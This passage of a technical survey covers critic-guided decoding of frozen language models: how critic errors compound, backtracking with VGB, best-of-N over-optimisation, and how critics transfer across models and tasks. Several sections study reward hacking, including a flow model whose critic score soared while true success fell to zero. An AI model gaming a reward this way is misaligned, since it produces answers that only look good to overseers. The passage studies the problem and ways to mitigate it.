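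A user can also have a preference that nobody has written down. Asawa and colleagues' advisers learned such preferences from rewards and passed them on as written instructions. When the user can state a preference, it makes sense to try an instruction first and add a scoring critic if the frozen model follows the instruction too loosely or too inconsistently.

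## What goes wrong when the critic is mistaken or pushed too hard?

A mistaken critic's small errors can add up and skew a long answer, and strong guidance can produce answers that score well only because the critic misjudges them. Keeping the language model frozen limits this second problem but doesn't prevent it.

### How accurate are critics?

CD's critics matched people's preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. The test should have been easier than steering because the critics judged complete replies rather than unfinished ones. Mudgal and colleagues call it a sanity check that a critic needs to pass, but not proof that the critic is reliable. They think noisy training data probably explains the gap. The critics were also trained on replies to Reddit conversations but tested on HH-RLHF, and this mismatch may have lowered their score.

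A critic can be wrong because it mispredicts the reward, or because the reward it correctly predicts is a poor measure of what people want. More training data helps with prediction. When Han and colleagues gave VAS critics three times as much training data, the critics' error fell and the average reward of the guided answers rose from 0.287 to 0.411. However, the critics had learned to predict this same reward, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

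### How small errors add up

Small errors matter under strong guidance because the decoding rule takes the exponential of each score. At η = 0.1, overrating a token by 0.01 makes it about 10% too likely relative to the others, and overrating it by 0.07 makes it twice as likely as it should be.

A toy example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows how such errors build up. The frozen model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every position, and an answer succeeds if it contains no *c*. An ideal guided model would write *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the critic overrates the chance of success by 10% whenever a prefix ends in *a*. The guided model still avoids *c*, but it writes *a* 52.4% of the time. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance from the ideal distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions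 give to the same set of answers.

| Length in tokens | Expected number of a's, ideal | Expected number, 10% error | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 98% |

At 100 tokens, an answer of only a's is already 105 times as likely as it should be. Every answer in this example still succeeds, so the only harm is a skewed choice among good answers. In a real task, the same drift could favour a stock phrase or weak reasoning that the critic slightly overrates.

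A timing error in the critic's scores can make guidance useless. In another of the paper's examples, every token is 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of ones, but the critic's scores are one token late. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and guidance changes nothing. With η equal to one divided by the answer's length, an ideal guided model would write 1 about 73% of the time and reach 0.62 on the objective, compared with 0.50 for the model guided by the late critic.

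Errors don't build up this way if the critic's scores are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. The guided model then follows the ideal distribution for that reward, and the only error is the difference between the two rewards. Training a critic by regression doesn't guarantee consistency. Some critics built from a language model's token probabilities are consistent by design. The researchers suggest this is why they seem to work better for choosing single tokens.

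### Deleting tokens to correct mistakes

The late critic can't help choose the current token, but its next score shows whether the last choice was poor. The paper's remedy, a decoding method called VGB, uses that score by sometimes deleting the last token.

When the reward is either one or zero, the critic estimates the chance that a prefix will lead to success. At each step, VGB does nothing half the time, which the mathematics requires. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its probability under the frozen model times the critic's value for the longer prefix. The weight for deleting is the critic's value for the current prefix.

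VGB is more likely to delete a prefix's last token when the critic scores that prefix higher than its continuations justify. Suppose the prefix is "Your parcel", the frozen model is equally likely to write "is" or "will" next, and the chance of a polite reply is 0.4 after "is" and 0.6 after "will". The weights are 0.2 for "is", 0.3 for "will" and 0.5 for deleting "parcel", so VGB deletes "parcel" half the time. If the critic had overrated "Your parcel" at 0.8, VGB would delete "parcel" 62% of the time.

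The main theorem assumes that the critic's value for every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, and that the exact reward is available for complete answers. VGB's complete answers then approach the ideal distribution even if ε stays large. In the long run, VGB moves from a prefix to a longer one as often as it moves back. How often it reaches a complete answer depends only on that answer's probability under the frozen model and its exact reward, so the critic's errors on prefixes affect how long VGB takes but not the final distribution.

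The theorem requires many steps, a number proportional to $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ for an answer of $H$ tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. With an exact critic, VGB deletes about as often as it adds, so it takes about 250,000 moves on average to reach 500 tokens for the first time. If each move added or deleted a block of 50 tokens instead, reaching ten blocks would take about 100 moves.

A trained critic is unlikely to be accurate on every prefix. Another theorem requires accuracy only on average over prefixes of ideal answers, and it doesn't need the exact reward. It promises much less. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an answer drawn from the ideal distribution is rarer under VGB by a factor of at most

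$$\frac{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\delta}$$

For 100 tokens, with ε and δ both 0.1, the factor is about 58,000. This bound is very loose, but it grows only linearly with length, whereas the distortion from ordinary guided decoding can grow exponentially.

The researchers also show that no efficient method can guarantee good results when the critic is accurate only by some more familiar measures, such as a low squared error in the soft values or a small average error on the frozen model's own text. Developers usually measure something similar when they test a critic on held-out data, so a good test result doesn't guarantee accurate steering.

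The experiments with VGB are small. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with ordinary token-by-token guidance (standard errors 8 and 7). About 37% of the test cases were distinct under both methods. To save time, the researchers stopped VGB at its first complete answer, so the theorems don't fully cover the version they tested.

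### When higher scores mean worse answers

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those the critic overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

The chosen answers can keep improving even when the critic overrates them. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top-scoring answer's lead over the average score is error and half is real quality, so quality keeps rising with more samples. Over-optimisation begins when the highest scores go to answers that are worse than those scored just below them, as when a politeness critic gives its top scores to grovelling, incoherent answers.

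Suppose we rank the frozen model's answers by the critic's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose also that true quality equals the rank up to 0.95, then falls steadily to zero at rank 1.

| Samples in best-of-N | Average rank of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The critic judges about 95% of the answers here correctly, but the answer it picks from thirty samples is no better than a single sample, and the answer it picks from a hundred is much worse.

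Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It covers best-of-N and some related methods. Although they call this the inevitability of reward hacking, the theorem also allows quality to keep rising. The theorem is also too broad, because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 61% of the time with 3 samples, 5% with 45 and 99% with 5,000, so quality changes direction twice. A narrower claim holds for best-of-N. If quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, a large enough N makes the chosen answers worse. Khalaf and colleagues also cite *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and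 colleagues, 2025) for a proof that best-of-N leads to reward hacking when N is large. That paper's remedy uses rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects sampled answers at random according to a rule instead of always taking the one with the top score.

For the ideal distribution over whole answers, there is a simple formula for when to stop. Writing $q$ for true quality and $r$ for the score that guides the model,

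$$\frac{d}{d(1/\eta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q, r)$$

Stronger guidance helps as long as the answers the critic scores higher tend to be better, among those the guided model writes at the current strength. When the covariance between score and quality reaches zero, further strength stops helping.

Khalaf and colleagues apply the same condition to soft best-of-N, which picks one of N answers at random with weights $e^{r/\eta}$. Their procedure, HedgeTune, takes answers scored by both the critic and a trusted source, perhaps a more expensive judge, and solves for the strength at which the covariance is zero. It chooses N for best-of-N in the same way. Quality can switch between rising and falling more than once, so plotting it over the whole range is safer than trusting the first solution.

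In a constructed test, the score was wrong for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. The best soft setting earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. The researchers also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on labels from a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning the setting avoided the decline in true reward. But when a score conflicts with true quality throughout, the best setting is no guidance.

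### Too much strength with the right reward

Guidance can also fail when the reward is exactly what the developer wants. Zhou and colleagues tested CD's rule on GSM8K, with a correct answer as the reward. As they increased guidance strength, the KL divergence rose and accuracy eventually fell below the unguided model's. With an exact critic, that rule never lowers the expected reward, so the drop suggests that the critic made scoring errors, probably on guided text unlike its training data.

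Using the same critic twice may not catch its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used the Q♯ critic both to guide answers and to choose among eight finished ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B on MATH.

| Answers | One answer | Majority vote | Critic's top choice | Vote weighted by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unguided | 69.1 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.5 |
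| GSM8K, guided | 78.4 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| MATH, unguided | 43.9 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| MATH, guided | 46.7 | 60.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 |

Guidance improved single answers and majority votes but barely changed the accuracy of the critic's top choice. This is probably because the critic rates the wrong answers that remain after guidance highly, so it can't filter them out. Agreement between answers is a partly independent signal, and combining it with the critic's scores worked best in every row.

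### Training a model against a fixed critic

A critic's errors do far more damage when they can change the model's weights. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a 105-million-parameter flow language model on puzzles such as making 24 from four numbers. A flow language model starts from random numbers, refines every position of the answer together over many steps, and then converts the result into tokens. The critic predicts success from a half-refined answer, and training changes the model's weights to raise the critic's score.

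When the researchers kept the critic fixed, its average score on the training batch rose from about 3 logits after 250 updates (a predicted 95% chance of success) to over 80 after 1,500 (near certainty). The true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to zero. On new puzzles, the model's success rate started at 44.0%, peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%.

Before this training, when the critic ranked several of the original model's attempts at a puzzle, its top choice was correct 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random pick. Training a better critic in advance didn't prevent the collapse, but refreshing the critic after every update to the model did. With these refreshes, which used new attempts that a program had checked, accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%.

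Even one update can go too far. Han, Hu and Liu moved the original model once in the direction the critic favoured. Moving it a quarter or half as far as a full training run raised accuracy by about 4 points. Moving it the full distance lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

The collapse is an extreme case, because the model learned directly from the gradient of the critic's score. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the scores of sampled text, which give less detailed information about how to raise them. It can still exploit a reward. For example, PPO earned a higher conciseness reward than VAS, but GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries less often.

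### How much does freezing the model help?

A frozen model's weights don't change, so the critic's errors can't accumulate in them. If guidance exploits a flaw in the critic on one prompt, the model still starts from its original distribution on the next. However, the model can sometimes adapt within a single conversation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that models can exploit reward signals during use through in-context learning, without any change to their weights.

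Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before. So if the critic's mean squared error on the frozen model's answers is $\varepsilon^2$, its mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. But a large N can still make rare mistakes common. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but the critic scores it above every good answer. Best-of-N returns such an answer about 1% of the time with ten samples, 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand.

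Repeated choices loosen the limit, because choosing the best of six blocks ten times in a row can make an answer up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, times as likely. A cap on KL divergence isn't a strong safeguard either. At a divergence of 10, the highest Mudgal and colleagues allowed in their comparisons, a guided model could always write an answer that the frozen model writes only once in 22,000 attempts. Failures of this kind happen with frozen models, as when ARGS produced gibberish at its usual strength.

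An exact check of the finished answer gives better protection where one exists. In a later stage of their study, Han, Hu and Liu used a critic to guide the model while it generated solutions for further training, and kept only the solutions that a program had verified. The critic's mistakes could therefore waste attempts but not put a wrong solution into the training data. With guidance, the model solved at least one version of 37,200 out of 50,000 arithmetic puzzles, compared with 31,200 without it.

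## Does a critic work with models and tasks it was not trained on?

Critics often help with models and tasks they were not trained on, but they usually help less, and sometimes they make results worse. Suppose a shop has trained a critic to guide one model's replies about late parcels. It might later switch to a newer model, use the critic for refund requests instead, or do both. Most experiments change only the model, as customers must do when a provider retires the one they use.

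### Whose completions does the critic predict?

A value function is the expected reward when a particular model finishes the text, so in principle it is specific to that model. Suppose a maths problem can be solved by listing every case or by a short algebraic argument. A weak model succeeds 40% of the time after starting a list and 10% after starting the algebra. A strong model succeeds 60% of the time after starting a list and 90% after starting the algebra.

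When guiding the strong model with average rewards at η = 0.1, a critic trained on the weak model's rollouts multiplies the odds of listing by $e^{(0.4-0.1)/0.1} \approx 20$. If the strong model was equally likely to start either way, it now makes a list 95% of the time, and its success rate falls from 75% to 61%. A critic trained on the strong model's own rollouts would have raised the success rate to 89%.

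The mismatch does not affect the probabilities if the two models' values differ by the same amount for every candidate, because the rescaling cancels a constant difference. For example, if the strong model had succeeded 70% of the time after a list and 40% after algebra, the weak model's critic would have underrated both openings by 30 points but still given the right probabilities. If a program keeps only the top-scoring block, the differences don't have to be equal, as long as the critic ranks the best block first.

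The two models' values also converge towards the end of an answer, because the value of a complete answer is its reward, whichever model wrote it. A critic should therefore transfer better when it ranks finished answers than when it steers their opening words. It should also transfer better when it scores politeness than when it scores correctness on a hard problem, because politeness depends less on the model's ability to work out the rest of the answer.

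A critic can fail if a new model's text is unlike anything in the critic's training data, even when the true values are the same for the old and new models. For example, a critic trained on short solutions may misjudge long ones.

*$V_0$* (2026) trains one value model on the results of many models, including about 247 training checkpoints per architecture. Each label is one checkpoint's success rate on a prompt over ten attempts, so a prompt's label depends on the checkpoint. The value model predicts success before the answer begins, so it can't steer a half-written answer. It can help decide which model should receive a question, and it beat rival methods at balancing accuracy against cost across 12 benchmarks.

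### Different vocabularies

A more practical problem for guided decoding is that models split text into tokens differently. One model may have a single token for "unfortunately" where another uses two. A whole-vocabulary critic returns a list of scores in a fixed order, one for each token in its vocabulary. If token 5,000 is "parcel" for the critic and "blue" for the new model, combining the critic's scores with the model's probabilities produces meaningless results. The program would have to match the two vocabularies, and some tokens would have no counterpart.

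A critic that returns a single score doesn't need the same vocabulary as the model it guides. The program converts the prefix and the candidate token to text, splits the text into the critic's tokens, and gets one score back. Han and colleagues used Pythia critics to guide both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, although the three model families have different vocabularies. They trained each critic for the model it guided, so this doesn't show that a critic works with a model it wasn't trained for.

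After conversion to text, a candidate may end mid-word, so the critic has to judge a fragment it seldom saw in training. Adding a candidate can also change how the critic's tokeniser splits the preceding letters, and the program must then redo some stored calculations.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the gradient of a reward model's score to steer diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together. It has a cruder fix for mismatched vocabularies. If a token is not in the reward model's vocabulary, the method sets its embedding to zero, so the reward model gets no information about that token. Gradient guidance still beat best-of-N, which avoids the mismatch by converting every candidate to text.

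Critics that choose among blocks or complete answers, or that give written advice, need only text, so they can move between model families without matching vocabularies.

### Scoring critics on other models

In an early test within one model family, Mudgal and colleagues trained their CD critics for PaLM 2-XXS, then used a length critic to guide PaLM 2-S and a helpfulness and harmlessness critic to guide PaLM 2-XS. Both critics did about as well as best-of-N, which needs no critic trained for a particular model. The researchers didn't train critics for the larger models, so the experiment doesn't show how much better such critics would have done.

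In Value-Guided Search, Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, trained to predict whether a DeepSeek model of the same size would succeed, to guide larger DeepSeek models on the same four maths competitions.

| Frozen model | Solutions per problem | Majority vote, % | Guided search, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 | 6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 5.9 |
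| 14B | 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 1.4 |

The critic helped the 7B model almost as much as it helped the model it was trained for. With the 14B model, the gain was close to the margin of error, and on AIME 2025 the guided model scored 59.6%, below the majority vote's 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 14B model's reasoning is starting to differ too much from the critic's training data. The larger models also had fewer solutions to choose from, so model size may not be the whole explanation.

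This critic was better prepared for larger models than most critics would be, because the openings in its training data came from models with up to 32 billion parameters, although the smallest model wrote all the completions. For the 7B and 14B models, the main results compare the search only with an unweighted vote, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from steering the reasoning and how much from weighting the final vote.

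Two older critics, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, barely improved on the 1.5B model's majority vote despite having 7 billion parameters each. Wang and colleagues think the long chains of reasoning were unlike the text these critics were trained on.

Sun and colleagues tested their critic, BBox-Adapter, across model families. They trained it on GPT-3.5's answers and then used it with davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, and with Mixtral 8x7B. The table shows scores in per cent before and after guidance. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are truthful and informative. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of the critic, and the GPT-3.5 row shows the results for the best one.

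| Frozen model | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, used in training | 66.6 → 72.3 | 67.5 → 74.3 | 77.0 → 83.6 |
| davinci-002 | 44.2 → 59.6 | 23.7 → 23.9 | 31.5 → 36.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.9 → 64.0 | 47.5 → 47.6 | 40.4 → 49.7 |

The critic helped both new models on two of the datasets but barely improved their maths. It had probably learned to detect GPT-3.5's mistakes and couldn't detect Mixtral's. A shortage of correct candidates is unlikely to be the reason, at least for Mixtral, which solves nearly half the problems unaided. The largest gain, on StrategyQA with davinci-002, may partly have come from the critic picking out answers in a usable form, since that model began below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

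BBox-Adapter's score depends by definition on the model it was trained with, because it measures how much more common an answer is among the good examples than in that model's output. A critic trained with GPT-3.5 will therefore favour an answer from the examples that GPT-3.5 seldom wrote, even when the critic is used with Mixtral and Mixtral already produces that answer often enough to need no boost.

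Sun and colleagues also trained a 0.1-billion-parameter critic specifically for Mixtral on StrategyQA. It raised Mixtral's score by 6.2 points to 66.1%. The critic trained for another model raised it by 4.1 points, about two thirds as much.

### Advice from critics trained with cheaper models

Asawa and colleagues trained their critics with inexpensive models and then used them to advise stronger ones, including models from other companies.

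| Task | Trained with | New model | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Kalamang to English, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang to English, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
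| Review length, reward out of 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Advice improved every result. The software runs were shorter and solved about as many issues as before. The tax gain is the most striking, but it amounts to four or five of the 25 test returns.

In translation, the models that scored lower without advice gained more from it. With advice from the same critic, GPT-4o mini rose from 33.1 to 45.8, Claude 4.5 Haiku from 40.2 to 45.1, and GPT-5 from 46.2 to 47.8. The critic seems to bring each model up to roughly the same level, so a model already near that level gains little. GPT-5's gain of 1.6 points is small but statistically significant.

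However, a stronger model is no more likely to guess a user's private preferences, so the review-length critic still helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet, although the reward of 0.84 was below the 0.94 that GPT-4o mini had reached. Asawa and colleagues saw a similar shortfall with GPT-5 and attributed it to advice tailored to GPT-4o mini's responses. For example, if a model tends to write too much, a critic may learn to request 8 words when the user wants 10. A model that counts accurately would then write 8 words and earn a reward of only 0.83.

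### Advice for other agents

Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie's critics with Qwen3-4B as the agent, then used them to guide three larger agents. The table shows success rates on MuSiQue's multi-step questions without and with the critic.

| Agent | Passages supplied | Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 21.6 → 46.9 | 10.4 → 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 → 41.6 | 19.9 → 20.8 |
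| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 → 55.9 | 26.7 → 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 → 51.0 | 20.1 → 26.3 |

The three new agents gained 9 to 13 points with supplied passages, compared with 25 for the agent used in training. They gained about 1 to 6 points with Wikipedia search, and the two smallest of these gains are well within the margin of error.

Training the critic mattered for these agents too. Advice from an untrained Qwen3-4B critic lowered Kimi K3's success rate with supplied passages from 38.6% to 34.4%, and advice from a second copy of Kimi K3 lowered it to 30.2%. Plausible advice can evidently mislead a capable model, even when the adviser is equally capable.

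A critic can also become specialized to the steps where one agent needs help. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the critic only at steps where Qwen3-4B asked for advice, instead of at random steps. This worked about as well on the original task but transferred less consistently, perhaps because other agents ask at different points. The best time for advice also differed between agents. When the program called the critic at a fixed step, Qwen3-4B did best with advice at step five and Qwen3-30B-A3B at step four.

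A critic that has learned to solve the task itself could help a weak model and hold back a stronger one, because a model that always copies the critic's solutions is right only as often as the critic.

### New tasks, with the same agent or a different one

A critic trained on one kind of conversation can help with others. Han and colleagues trained theirs on HH-RLHF dialogue, and it also raised scores on MT-Bench.

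Polezhaev and colleagues tested a larger change of task by applying the two critics trained on MuSiQue, one with supplied passages and one with Wikipedia search, to three new tasks. DeepDive consists of questions that require searching the web. The retail and airline tasks come from τ³, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a company's tools while following its rules. The critics guided Qwen3-4B, the agent used in their training, and Qwen3.8-27B, which was new to them. The table gives success rates in per cent.

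| Agent | Critic's training | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No critic | 26.95 | 44.69 | 31.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supplied passages | 29.10 | 45.00 | 37.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | Wikipedia search | 34.38 | 48.75 | 36.88 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No critic | 48.83 | 50.31 | 74.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Supplied passages | 44.53 | 59.06 | 75.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Wikipedia search | 49.80 | 58.12 | 78.12 |

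The success rate rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though several gains are tiny. In the other, on DeepDive, it fell from 48.83% to 44.53%, which could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 1.6 and 3.2 points. Those errors reflect only variation between repeated runs. The test sets are small (64 DeepDive questions, 40 retail tasks and 20 airline tasks), so a different selection of tasks might also have changed the results.

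When both the agent and the task are new, the clearest gains are on retail, at 8 to 9 points. In one case, a customer wanted to change both the delivery address and the watch in an order, but changing the watch would lock the address. The critic trained on Wikipedia search told the agent to make both changes and listed the new address before the watch. The agent updated the address first, and both changes succeeded. With an untrained critic, the agent changed the watch first and then had to transfer the customer to a human.

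Agent-RRM, a critic trained on a stronger model's critiques and scores, lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the airline tasks from 74.38% to 49.38%. On the retail tasks, it sometimes reviewed steps the agent had already taken when the customer had since asked for something else. For example, it assessed a plan to exchange a camera after the customer had decided to cancel the order.

### Why the same advice helps one agent and distracts another

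Small and large agents tend to make opposite mistakes when they search for information. Polezhaev and colleagues examined the critic trained on Wikipedia search and found that Qwen3-4B often stopped before it had enough evidence on DeepDive and benefited most from advice to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, which could distract it, and it benefited most from advice to answer with the evidence it had.

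These comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the difference. The agents determined when to request advice, and the critic based its advice on their progress. The critic may recommend answering more often on questions where the agent has already found the information it needs.

Still, the pattern may explain the uneven transfer. A critic trained with an agent that gives up early can earn rewards by urging it to search again, which is poor advice for an agent that already searches too long. This may be why the critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive, although the analysis didn't cover that critic. It would also explain why, with supplied passages, Qwen3-4B's original critic added so little once direct training had improved the agent.

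### Does the frozen model keep its other abilities?

The frozen model keeps all its abilities when the critic is switched off, because its weights haven't changed. But a critic left on during unrelated requests could still do harm.

Asawa and colleagues tested this with two critics trained for GPT-4o mini, one on users' preferred review lengths and the other on students' preferred styles of maths explanation. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500 was essentially the same with advice from either critic as without it. They also paired a review-length critic with a model from the GPT-5 family and found no loss in performance on MATH-500, Kalamang translation or a code-execution test.

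This suggests that irrelevant advice does little harm, since a model solving an equation can easily ignore advice about the length of a review. Advice that seems relevant but is wrong is more dangerous. The untrained tax critic, for example, made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate.

A scoring critic is harder for the model to ignore because it changes the probabilities directly. Han and colleagues tested their dialogue critic on multiple-choice medical questions and compared it with a DPO model that had the same win rate on dialogue. The starting model answered 33.8% correctly, the guided model 31.1% and the DPO model 25.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so DPO lost about nine tenths of the starting model's advantage over guessing, and guidance lost about three tenths. The starting model scored not far above guessing, so this is a weak test of how well guidance preserves expertise.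 An operator who can recognise medical questions could switch the critic off for them and get the full 33.8%. Doing the same after DPO would require keeping the original model as well.
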